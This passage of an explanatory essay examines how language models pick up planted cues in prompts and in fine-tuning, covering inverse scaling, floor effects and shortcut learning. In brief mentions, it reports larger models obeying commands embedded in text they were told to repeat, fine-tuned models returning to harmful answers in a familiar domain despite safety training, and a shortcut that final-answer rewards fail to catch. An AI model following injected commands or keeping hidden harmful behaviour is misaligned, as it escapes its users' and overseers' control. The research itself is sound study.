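The two GPT-2 models fit the claim. Among the OPT models, the word cue did about the same harm at the three smaller sizes and twice as much at 13 billion parameters, so the trend depends on one model. Even if size made no difference, the largest of four models would have the biggest average drop one time in four. With the sentence cue, the four OPT averages are within five points of each other and show no trend.

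The results on individual datasets support the claim slightly more. Counting the offensive-language dataset OLID, the OPT results cover eight combinations of dataset and cue, and the 13B model had the biggest drop in six of them. But the drop did not rise with every step in size in any of the eight. With the sentence cue on product reviews, the 13B model lost 35 points, while the three smaller ones lost 49 to 59. The paper's opening figure shows SST2 results for only the three larger OPT models. It omits the 1.3B model, which lost 5.75 points to the word cue on that dataset, more than the 2.7B model's 0.82.

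Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, since just adding a cue to the prompt changed an OPT model's accuracy by up to 4.9 points.

The main experiments used four demonstrations, which may also have exaggerated how much more the largest model relies on planted cues than the smaller ones. When Tang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on SST2 with the sentence cue, the 13B OPT model lost the most accuracy with four, but the three smaller models lost the most with two. A fair comparison of sizes would show each model's accuracy loss at every number of demonstrations tested.

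Tang and colleagues also report inverse scaling in information extraction, but their OPT results there suggest the opposite. When the task was to copy out a film director's name, the word cue lowered accuracy by 15.6, 13.9, 6.8 and 6.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Clean accuracy was between 80.7% and 82.9% for all four, so differences in ability can't explain why the drop shrank. The other cue showed no clear trend (8.3, 8.2, 3.5 and 7.9 points). Only the GPT-2 models fit the claim here, with a bigger drop for the larger model in three of four comparisons.

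### How low accuracy hides a cue's effect

Because GPT2-base did no better than guessing on clean reviews, it had little accuracy to lose, and comparing its drop with that of a capable model is misleading. This is called a floor effect. Suppose, as before, that a model follows the cue on a share q of the reviews and labels the rest with its clean accuracy a. Then

drop = a − (1 − q) × a = q × a

A model that follows the cue on a fifth of the reviews loses 19 points if its clean accuracy is 93%, but only 10 if that accuracy is 51%.

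Dividing each drop by the clean accuracy gives an estimate of q. For the sentence cue, the estimate is 36% for GPT2-base and 34%, 40%, 34% and 36% for the OPT models in order of size. The smallest and largest models in the study therefore have the same estimate, although their drops differ by 15 points. For the word cue, the correction changes little. The estimates are 2% and 54% for the GPT-2 models, and 11%, 7%, 10% and 22% for the OPT models.

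Even so, GPT2-base's low figure for the word cue doesn't show that the model is robust, because it could barely judge the reviews by meaning. Accuracy can also fall below chance, since the sentence cue pushed the same model far below 50% on product reviews.

The ranking of the models also depends on whether they are compared by the drop or by the final score. With the sentence cue, the 13B model still labelled 60% of the reviews correctly, slightly more than any other OPT model. With the word cue it labelled 73% correctly, fewer than the others. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar split in Codex, a model for writing code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but their scores also fell further from those on bug-free prompts. The final score matters more to a user who wants correct output,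 but studying the cue's influence requires the change in score.

The same problem affects a newer result. Liu reports that larger models are more strongly biased toward a label when every demonstration has it. The accuracy gap between balanced and single-label prompts was widest for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, at 86 points. But five of the six models scored 0% or 1% with single-label prompts, so their gaps nearly equaled their accuracy with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B had the widest gap because its balanced-label accuracy was the highest. The only model that did noticeably better with single-label prompts, at 12%, was the larger of the two Llama models.

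### Judging a bet by its outcome

Better-known evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie and colleagues received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winner, Hindsight Neglect, closely resembles a planted-cue test.

Each prompt describes a series of bets and asks whether the person made the right decision. In one demonstration, a man has a 70% chance of earning 250 dollars and a 30% chance of losing 5. He plays and wins, and the answer is yes. In another, he has a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of earning 5. He plays and loses, and the answer is no. In all ten demonstrations, good bets pay off and bad ones don't. The final question breaks the pattern:

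| | |
|---|---|
| Chances | 94% to lose 50 dollars, 6% to earn 5 |
| Expected value | 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars |
| Outcome | He earns 5 dollars |
| Right decision? | No by expected value, yes by outcome |

The intended rule is to judge the bet by its expected value, and the cue rule is to judge it by its outcome. Both rules fit every demonstration, but they give different answers to the final question, as in an anti-shortcut test. The human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked.

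The smallest models scored about 50%. Accuracy fell below 50% once training compute reached roughly 10²² operations, and the larger models in several families were consistently wrong. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the small models could neither do the task nor pick up the pattern, while the larger ones could pick it up. They measure size by training compute, which grows with both parameters and training text, so the trend isn't an effect of parameter count alone.

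The outcome of a bet is also a less arbitrary cue than "water". Even without seeing demonstrations, a person might well judge whether a gambler "made the right decision" by the result. An experimenter could measure how much the demonstrations contributed by asking the same final questions without them, or with demonstrations in which some good bets lose and some bad ones win. Without such a control, we can't rule out that larger models did worse partly because they understood this everyday use of the phrase.

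### Three stages

Accuracy may fall and then recover as models get larger, forming a U when plotted against scale. McKenzie and colleagues describe tasks that contain an easier "distractor" task, such as reading off whether the gambler won. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easier one and gives its answer, which is wrong. A still larger model can do the intended task and identify it as the one required, so its accuracy recovers.

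A small calculation makes this concrete. Let t be the share of questions on which a model follows the intended rule correctly. On the rest, it follows the cue with probability d and otherwise guesses. On a two-answer task where the cue is always wrong,

score = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

| Stage | t | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly follows the cue | 0.10 | 0.80 | 19% |
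| Mostly does the task | 0.95 | 1.00 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the ability to detect a cue can keep rising while reliance on it rises and then falls. The third model rarely fails to apply the intended rule, but it would follow the cue whenever it did.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the contest's 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues call the three-stage explanation speculative, and they did not measure how well the models performed the distractor tasks alone. On several of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest,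 so a U-shaped curve doesn't mean that a task is solved.

Further scaling doesn't always improve performance either. In another prize task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying commands inside them. Performance improved with scale at first, then worsened as larger models became more likely to follow the commands. A trend measured on small models, whether improving or worsening, can therefore reverse in larger ones.

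### What GPT-4 and later models scored

McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents this as a reversal of the trend. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to size. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models.

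More recent models also do well on Hindsight Neglect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that accuracy was mostly near-perfect whether the models reasoned briefly or at length. The contest's data had been public for some time, so the models may have seen the task in training. New bets with a different misleading pattern would be a stronger test.

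These scores refute the idea that more capable models must fail this kind of test. They don't show that the same models would resist every planted cue. Calculating the expected value of a bet gives a clear answer, but a lukewarm review may be ambiguous.

A second prize task, Repetitive Algebra, shows how accuracy can change with scale even if reliance on cues doesn't. The prompt contains nine simple equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a new equation. The options for the new equation are 39 and 35, and 39 is correct. A model that copies the most frequent answer is therefore always right, while one that copies the most recent answer is always wrong. If small models copied the most frequent answer and large models copied the most recent, accuracy would fall with scale although both relied on a cue.

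The results varied by family. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse with scale, PaLM improved, and most of the OPT results improved or followed a U-shaped curve. GPT-4 was almost perfect, as were most of the later models that Gema and colleagues tested. Where inverse scaling occurred, it may mean only that larger models relied on a different shortcut.

### Planted grammatical patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

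In 2023, researchers planted cues in demonstrations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using six grammatical patterns from McCoy and colleagues' inference tests, such as a premise in the passive voice. In each prompt, eight of the 16 demonstrations contained the pattern and shared a label, either entailment or non-entailment. The other eight were ordinary inference examples with the opposite label. The models then labelled 1,000 entailment pairs and 1,000 non-entailment pairs, all containing the pattern.

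A model that followed the pattern would give every pair the same label, so it would get one class right and the other wrong. The table shows the accuracy gap between the two classes in percentage points, first without demonstrations and then with the pattern linked to each label in turn.

| Pattern | GPT-3.5: none | Entailment | Non-entailment | GPT-4: none | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
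| Passive voice | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap with a relative clause | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared word sequence with a relative clause | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause embedded under a verb | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

With planted patterns, GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5 in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the exception, the demonstrations paired embedded clauses, such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", with non-entailment. GPT-4 gave almost every pair the same label, and its accuracy fell from 58% to 51%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59% to 78% with the same kind of demonstrations.

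GPT-3.5's gap for adverbs was already 85 points without any demonstrations, so the planted demonstrations account for little of its 92-point gap. They widened the gap from its no-demonstration level in six of 12 cases for GPT-3.5 and in two for GPT-4. In many other cases the gap shrank, probably because correctly labelled examples also helped the models understand the task.

This evidence goes against a simple rule that more capable models rely more on cues. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

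### Why following a cue can take ability

To follow the cue "water", a model must detect that the word occurs with one label and then give that label to a review whose meaning suggests the other. Both steps are also useful in prompts without planted cues, where a user may want to teach the model an unfamiliar rule.

Experiments with flipped labels test this ability more directly. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that large models could override what they had learned in training and follow the flipped labels, while small models largely kept to the usual meanings. The small models looked more accurate by ordinary standards only because they had failed to learn from the prompt. Krishna Kumar's later finding that models of up to 12 billion parameters never correctly applied flipped meanings fits this pattern.

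When every label in a prompt is flipped, the demonstrations contradict the usual rule, so a model that follows them is doing what the evidence supports. With a planted cue such as "water", the usual rule still fits the demonstrations. A larger model's greater ability to learn new rules therefore makes cue-following possible, but we can't predict from that ability which rule the model will choose when both fit.

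In another test from the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers inserted the letters "cf" into half of 16 film reviews and labelled those eight positive. In one version, the reviews were a random mix of positive and negative, and the other eight kept their correct labels. GPT-4 called only 11% of the test reviews with "cf" positive, and GPT-3.5 called 17% positive. In the second version, all 16 reviews were negative, so sentiment couldn't explain the positive labels, but "cf" explained them perfectly. The share of test reviews with "cf" called positive rose to 89% for GPT-4 but only to 30% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still labelled 95% of ordinary reviews correctly.

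GPT-4 was thus slightly less likely to follow the cue when sentiment could still partly explain the demonstrations' labels, and far more likely when only the cue could explain them. Its answers depended more on what the demonstrations supported. An experimenter who ran only the second version would conclude that the more capable model was more easily misled by planted cues.

Another possible reason for a size effect comes from theory. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) analysed simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In their analysis, smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features of a task, while larger ones cover more features and so are more easily distracted by noise. If real models behave similarly, a large model could pick up a faint regularity that a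 small one misses. But the simplified models lack the extensive training that might teach a real model to ignore such a regularity.

### Copying words and resisting false claims

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, come closer to isolating the effect of model size. They studied models' tendency to favour a word simply because it appeared in the prompt. In a typical test, they put a short text before a factual query, as in "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", and measured how much this raised the model's raw score for "Calculator" as the next word. In another condition, the added text was a false claim, such as that the capital is Munich.

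They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost for a random word rose from 0.82 in the smallest to 1.97 in the largest, while the boost for a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. Kukreja and colleagues fitted both trends with a power law,

boost = c × Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The exponent b was +0.22 for random words and −0.33 for false claims. It had the same signs in the Pythia models, at +0.16 and −0.26. The Pythia result is especially useful because its developers trained every size on the same text, whereas the larger Cerebras-GPT models also saw more text.

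Size can therefore strengthen one kind of influence from the prompt while weakening another. "Water" is more like the random word than the false claim, but that similarity doesn't clearly support Tang and colleagues, who measure how often the model answers "Positive" rather than how often it repeats "water". The prompt contains both "Positive" and "Negative", so a general tendency to copy words would boost both labels. A model must also connect the cue with one of them, which Kukreja and colleagues did not test. Even in the largest Cerebras-GPT model, the random word got a smaller boost than the false answer.

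Other 2026 results show no clear size effect. Tong and colleagues found that ambiguous examples harmed smaller and larger Qwen3 models equally. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined accidental correlations that the open 8B, 70B and 405B Tülu 3 models had picked up from their shared fine-tuning data. For example, the models tended to leave out a conversational opening when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". All three had clearly learned the correlations, the smallest most consistently, but there was no obvious trend across sizes. These correlations came from training, so the result is only indirect evidence about cues in prompts.

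### Longer reasoning as another kind of scale

Developers can also give a model more computation without changing its size, by letting it reason longer before it answers. Gema and colleagues tested whether this makes models rely on the wrong features. They asked models to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using details such as stress, sleep and hours of study. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73.

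Without demonstrations, more reasoning made some models less accurate. Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mostly on study time when it answered immediately, but sleep and stress influenced them more as it reasoned for longer. The model could construct a plausible story about a tired student, even though tiredness mattered little in the data. Other models showed no consistent trend, and Qwen3-32B became more accurate.

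Demonstrations largely corrected the problem. With 8 or 16 students and their actual grades in the prompt, every model made smaller errors, and o3-mini was the only one of the nine whose predictions still got worse with longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4 now relied mainly on study time at every reasoning length. According to Gema and colleagues, the models matched the new student to the most similar students in the prompt and used their grades as a guide.

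This works only if the examples are representative. In a second experiment, the researchers built data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each of several groups. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error, in grade points.

| Demonstrations | Typical error |
|---|---|
| From the same group as the new student | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| From a mix of groups | 0.5 to 0.65 |
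| From a different group | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Reasoning length, which ranged from about 100 to 20,000 tokens, made no noticeable difference to these errors. The models may have failed to overcome the misleading examples because nothing in the prompt showed that the new student came from a different group. A planted cue creates a similar difficulty when the cue and the intended rule both fit all the demonstrations, although a model can at least recognise that "water" has nothing to do with sentiment.

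How the researchers vary reasoning length also matters. Gema and colleagues asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning in one experiment. In another, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. This comparison keeps the question the same, but an answer may be long because the model was already confused. A drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the extra reasoning caused it when the experimenter sets the length.

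### A comparison that would isolate size

"Larger", "newer" and "more capable" often go together, but they describe different changes. Instruction tuning can change how a model uses cues without changing its size, and the change is not always an improvement. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 model that Si and colleagues tested chose the intended feature more often than the base model did. But McKenzie and colleagues found stronger inverse scaling in some model families after instruction tuning, on a prize task that asked models to repeat sentences containing mistakes. Training a model to reason is another change, and in Chua and Evans's black-square test, the reasoning models' switching rates overlapped with those of the other models.

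| Comparison | What changes | What it can show about size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base and GPT2-large, four OPT models | Mainly size, but also ability at the task | Weak evidence, without margins of error |
| Families in the Inverse Scaling Prize | Parameters, training text or both | The effect of training compute |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Nothing about size alone |
| Pythia models | Size, with the same training text | Its effect on copying words, not on planted cues |
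| One model at several reasoning lengths | Computation per answer | Nothing, because size is constant |

To isolate size, an experimenter could run the "water" test on base Pythia models, which share their training text. Every model should get the same demonstrations and test reviews, with and without the cue. Using only reviews that all the models label correctly without the cue would largely remove the floor effect. Each model's clean accuracy on those reviews would be 100%, so the drop in accuracy with the cue would directly estimate how often it follows the cue. This selection favours easy reviews, so the experimenter should also report results for the full set. If the smallest models label too few reviews correctly for a useful comparison, as they may, the experimenter should leave them out instead of counting them as robust.

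The test should use several cues and different numbers of demonstrations, because Tang and colleagues' trend changed with both. In the OPT models, their averages for the sentence cue suggested that size had no effect, while their results for the word cue suggested a sudden increase at the largest size. A second set of prompts, in which only the cue explains the labels, would measure how well each model can learn the cue. If larger models followed the cue more often in those prompts, but no more often when the meaning of the text also explained the labels, size would have improved their ability to learn from examples without making them rely more on shortcuts.

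Instruction tuning and reasoning need separate comparisons. To test instruction tuning, the experimenter should compare a base model with its tuned version at each size. To test reasoning, the experimenter should run the same model with reasoning switched off and then at several fixed reasoning lengths. Comparing a small base model with a large reasoning model would change size, instruction tuning and reasoning all at once.

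## How this differs from learning shortcuts by training

So far, the planted cue has mostly been in the prompt. A model can also encounter a cue during gradient training, which uses data to adjust the model's weights. If an experimenter trained the model on the four "water" reviews instead of putting them in the prompt, the intended rule and the cue rule would still both fit every example.

### The same four reviews by both routes

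With few-shot prompting, the model processes the four labelled reviews and the new one together. Its weights θ stay fixed, and only its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text, change. The probability of label y for the new review x is p(y | P, x; θ), and any link between "water" and Positive comes from the prompt P.

In fine-tuning, the model typically labels each review separately, without demonstrations. A training program computes a loss, such as −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), which is large when the model gave the correct label a low probability. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the average loss L:

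θ ← θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the step size. After many steps the model has new weights, θ′, and labels the fifth review with p(y | x; θ′). Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it scores answers the model generates instead of comparing them with a given label.

If each model receives only "Stale jokes and a wooden lead. water", the prompted model no longer has the demonstrations that linked "water" to Positive. The fine-tuned model keeps whatever link it learned, in this conversation and every later one. A cue in a prompt can last beyond one conversation only if something outside the model keeps it, such as an application that sends the same demonstrations with every request.

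Training makes a lasting change to a model's weights that researchers can inspect and edit, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, separated the result into components and removed the weaker ones. On one dataset, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by a shortcut up to fivefold while lowering accuracy by less than two points.

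Training on a shortcut can also damage the ability that the intended rule needs. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that image classifiers trained on a shortcut learned to encode the cue, mostly in their earlier layers, and forgot the intended feature, mostly in their later ones. A misleading prompt may stop a model from using its knowledge of sentiment, but the model still has that knowledge for the next prompt.

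Learning from a prompt and learning by training may still involve similar computations. Some theoretical work has shown that a transformer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, at least for simple regression problems, but the result exists only in the activations for that prompt.

### What breaks a tie in training

When the intended rule and the cue-based rule both fit every demonstration in a prompt, the model follows whichever it was already biased toward. Gradient training is also biased toward some rules, and a very small model is enough to show where that bias comes from.

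Describe each review by two numbers. Meaning, m, is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The cue, c, is +2 if "water" is present and −2 if it is absent. The larger number represents a feature that is easier for the network to read. The model answers Positive when

w₁ × m + w₂ × c > 0

and both weights start at zero. In the training reviews, m and c always have the same sign, and c is twice as large. Each gradient step therefore raises w₂ by twice as much as w₁. On a negative review with "water", m is −1 and c is +2, so weights of 1 and 2 give a score of −1 + 4 = 3, and the model answers Positive. The easier feature wins although both fit the data perfectly. If meaning were the easier feature to read, as it may be in a model that has already trained on a great deal of text, meaning would win.

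*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) measured a similar effect in small networks. One input always determined the label but had 500 possible values to learn. Another was easier to learn, with only two values, but was sometimes wrong. A one-layer network needed about 11,100 steps to reach perfect accuracy when the easy input was right 96% of the time, compared with about 580 when it was no better than a coin flip. The networks tended to get stuck for a while at the accuracy that the easy input alone could give.

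Pretraining shortened the delay, cutting the steps a two-layer network needed from about 1,950 to 860. Chiang attributes this to the model's training in guessing missing words, which lets it estimate a cue word from the rest of the sentence and use that estimate in place of the word itself. This should help with a cue like "nobody" in a contradiction, because the surrounding text affects how likely the word is. It should help much less with a planted "water", which nothing in the review predicts.

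*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same kind of preference in reinforcement learning, using planted cues such as a "$" or "#" before the text. *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that a cue's meaning also matters. Needless searches on mathematics problems rose by up to 39 points when the researchers planted search-related tags in the factual questions, but by at most 3.5 points when they planted code-related tags. The task was the same in both cases, so the tags probably caused the difference.

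Both few-shot prompting and training can lead a model to rely on either cues or meaning. In prompting, the outcome depends on the model's priors. In training, it also depends on how quickly each feature reduces the loss and when training stops.

### How a few counterexamples made fine-tuned models more robust

Suppose 1% of the training reviews break the pattern, as a negative review with "water" does. In the two-number model, the first step still raises w₂ by almost twice as much as w₁, so the model gets these counterexamples wrong. But as its loss on the ordinary reviews shrinks, the counterexamples account for a growing share of the remaining slope. They push w₁ up and w₂ down until meaning outweighs the cue. A small share of counterexamples can therefore be enough to correct the model, but only late in training.

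Tu, Lalwani and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They wanted to know why pretrained models such as BERT did better than earlier ones on McCoy and colleagues' test, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise often doesn't make the hypothesis true. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with more pretraining, scored 77.1%.

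All of the models had been fine-tuned on MNLI, an inference dataset with 393,000 examples. Tu and colleagues found 727 neutral or contradiction pairs that went against the overlap rule, or about one example in 540. To test whether such examples mattered, they removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance. Removing the same number of examples at random did no comparable harm.

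That 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap must therefore have helped too, so the result doesn't show that 727 counterexamples alone would be enough. It does show that pretraining had not taught the models to reject the overlap rule in general, since they needed fine-tuning examples that contradicted it.

The counterexamples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on the harder test kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary score levelled off would have produced a less robust model.

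The number of counterexamples needed depends on the task. A paraphrase dataset of 364,000 question pairs contained 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. Models trained on this dataset scored 36% to 43% on a test made of similar pairs, and pretraining hardly helped. Tu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are harder to learn from because the sentences are longer and more complex. When they trained models directly on examples from the two tests, every model quickly reached 100% on the inference test but struggled to reach 90% on the paraphrase test.

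*ContextLift* (2026) shows that counterexamples have to contain the cue. It studies models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one domain, such as insecure code. After further training on general safety data, the models seem well behaved, but they give harmful answers again when a prompt resembles the original domain. General safety data contains no good answers in that domain, so it leaves the correlation between the domain and harmful answers in place. Adding good answers in that domain breaks the correlation. Similarly, thousands more negative reviews without "water" would not contradict the cue rule.

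A prompt can also contain counterexamples, but a single one among 16 demonstrations makes up 6% of them. Si and colleagues replaced half of their demonstrations with counterexamples, and GPT-3 still followed sentiment instead of punctuation. This experiment differs in too many ways from the one by Tu and colleagues to show whether each counterexample has more effect in training or in a prompt.

### Fine-tuning with 10% and 90% spurious data

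In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training data that contained a misleading pattern. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer good answers to bad ones, and KTO, a related method, uses answers marked as good or bad.

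The table shows average accuracy across the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% spurious data.

| Pattern in the good training answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a needless common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Document questions: a needless common word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document questions: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
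| Mathematics: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: answer never early in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

The first three rows are the closest to a planted cue. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.4 points in any of their nine comparisons, and it rose in seven. The biggest losses came from training models to reply "no answer" to nearly everything, which teaches a wrong response directly and gives the models little opportunity to learn a hidden rule.

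The models may have learned to use the words and dates despite these small changes. The patterns were in the answers, not the questions, and a correct answer with a needless date is still correct. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the extra words appeared, so a model could have fully learned the pattern with no drop in accuracy. They also had no condition with 0% spurious data, and 10% may already be enough to teach a pattern.

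### A cue that triggered needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use* measured the effect of the cue itself. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it doesn't. The cue was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. They varied the proportion of questions with this instruction that were factual, then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the instruction. The table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to the search rate.

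| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Harder mathematics | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

Before training, the same instruction changed the search rate by less than half a point. The link between the instruction and the search rate therefore came from training, and it affected new prompts that contained no examples.

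The effect seems to disappear between 80% and 70%. But the researchers tested only one cue and trained one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs could have made the change look more sudden than it is. They leave open whether other cues or larger training runs would have the same threshold.

At the 80% level, one cued question in five was a counterexample, yet the shortcut persisted. In MNLI, fewer than one example in 500 fully contradicted the overlap rule, but pretrained models still learned something from them. Training length may explain part of the difference. The tool-use model trained for 30 steps of 64 questions each, about two passes through its data, while Tu and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes.

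The reward probably matters too. Training penalizes a model for mislabeling a counterexample in MNLI. But a model that runs a pointless search on a mathematics problem and then solves it still gets the full reward, so the counterexample does little to discourage the search. A developer who checks only final answers can miss the shortcut for the same reason.

### Rules from weights, resemblance from prompts

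Few studies put the same material through both routes. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, did so with artificial stimuli made of two features. Only one feature determined the label. The models saw three of the four possible combinations and then had to label the fourth. In terms of film reviews, the design looks like this:

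| Review | "water" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Present | Positive |
| Positive | Absent | Positive |
| Negative | Absent | Negative |
| Negative | Present | ? |

A model that generalizes by rule finds the one feature that explains all the labels, here meaning, and answers Negative. A model that generalizes by exemplar compares the last review with the examples it has seen. That review shares the word "water" with one positive example and its meaning with the negative one, so this model should give each label half the time.

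Small transformers that had learned the three combinations through their weights always followed the rule, while those that saw them only in context behaved like pure exemplar models. This may help explain the harm in Tang and colleagues' one-in-eight experiment, whose prompts had the same structure as the table.

This contrast isn't fixed, however. When Chan and colleagues first trained a transformer on sequences that required a rule, it followed rules in context too. They also tested language models of three sizes, but only in context. The model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, the one with 7 billion was less so, and the one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model.

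A model that follows rules can still follow the cue when it matches the label perfectly, because "contains water" then fits the examples as well as any other rule. In a control condition where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the 70-billion-parameter model tended to generalize by colour. Its existing preference determined which feature it used, as in Si and colleagues' experiments.

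### Fine-tuning and prompting the same models

Many researchers thought that prompting was less prone to shortcuts than fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that the evidence often came from comparing a prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. They ran a fairer test on seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model got 16 examples, either in its prompt or as training data that it went through 40 times, and they repeated this with ten sets of examples.

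They used McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test to look for a shortcut. For models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting scored within three points of each other on average. Fine-tuning was 9 to 12 points better at 6.7 billion and 8 to 11 points better at 13 billion, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. At 30 billion, it matched prompting with examples from one dataset and was two points worse with examples from the other. Fine-tuning also mostly did better with the Pythia models.

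So fine-tuning isn't inherently more prone to this shortcut. But the experiment doesn't show how easily each method picks up a new shortcut. Few MNLI pairs have complete overlap, so most random sets of 16 examples would contain none, and the models' bias towards overlap probably came largely from something other than those examples. Many of the prompted models also scored about 50%, which a model would get either by guessing or by always answering "entailment", so the fine-tuned models may have done better partly because they had a better grasp of the task.

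The comparison also depends on when training stops. The figures above come from the versions of each model that did best on ordinary questions. When Mosbach and colleagues picked the versions that did best on the overlap test, smaller fine-tuned models also looked robust. A developer can do this only with an existing test for the shortcut, although 50 examples were enough to tell good versions from bad ones.

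More training data improved the larger models' performance on the overlap test, but not the smallest model's. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) had found that more data made a model with 350 million parameters rely more on such shortcuts. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that model's small size.

### Facts learned in one direction

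Another kind of generalization works clearly better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. One dataset described fictional celebrities in sentences that put the name before the description. In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose among four names.

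With the documents in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, scoring below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It consistently favored names it had been trained to predict, regardless of the question. This is also a shortcut, though nobody planted it. The training data included a second set of celebrities whose names came both before and after their descriptions, so some names were frequent answers in training and others never were.

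The advantage was smaller when nonsense words replaced the names, and it almost disappeared when the model had to reason about a category from a single fact. The two routes also weren't perfectly matched, since the prompt held only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets because longer prompts made the model perform worse. More importantly, no irrelevant feature competed with a correct rule, so the experiment can't show which route would resist "water" better.

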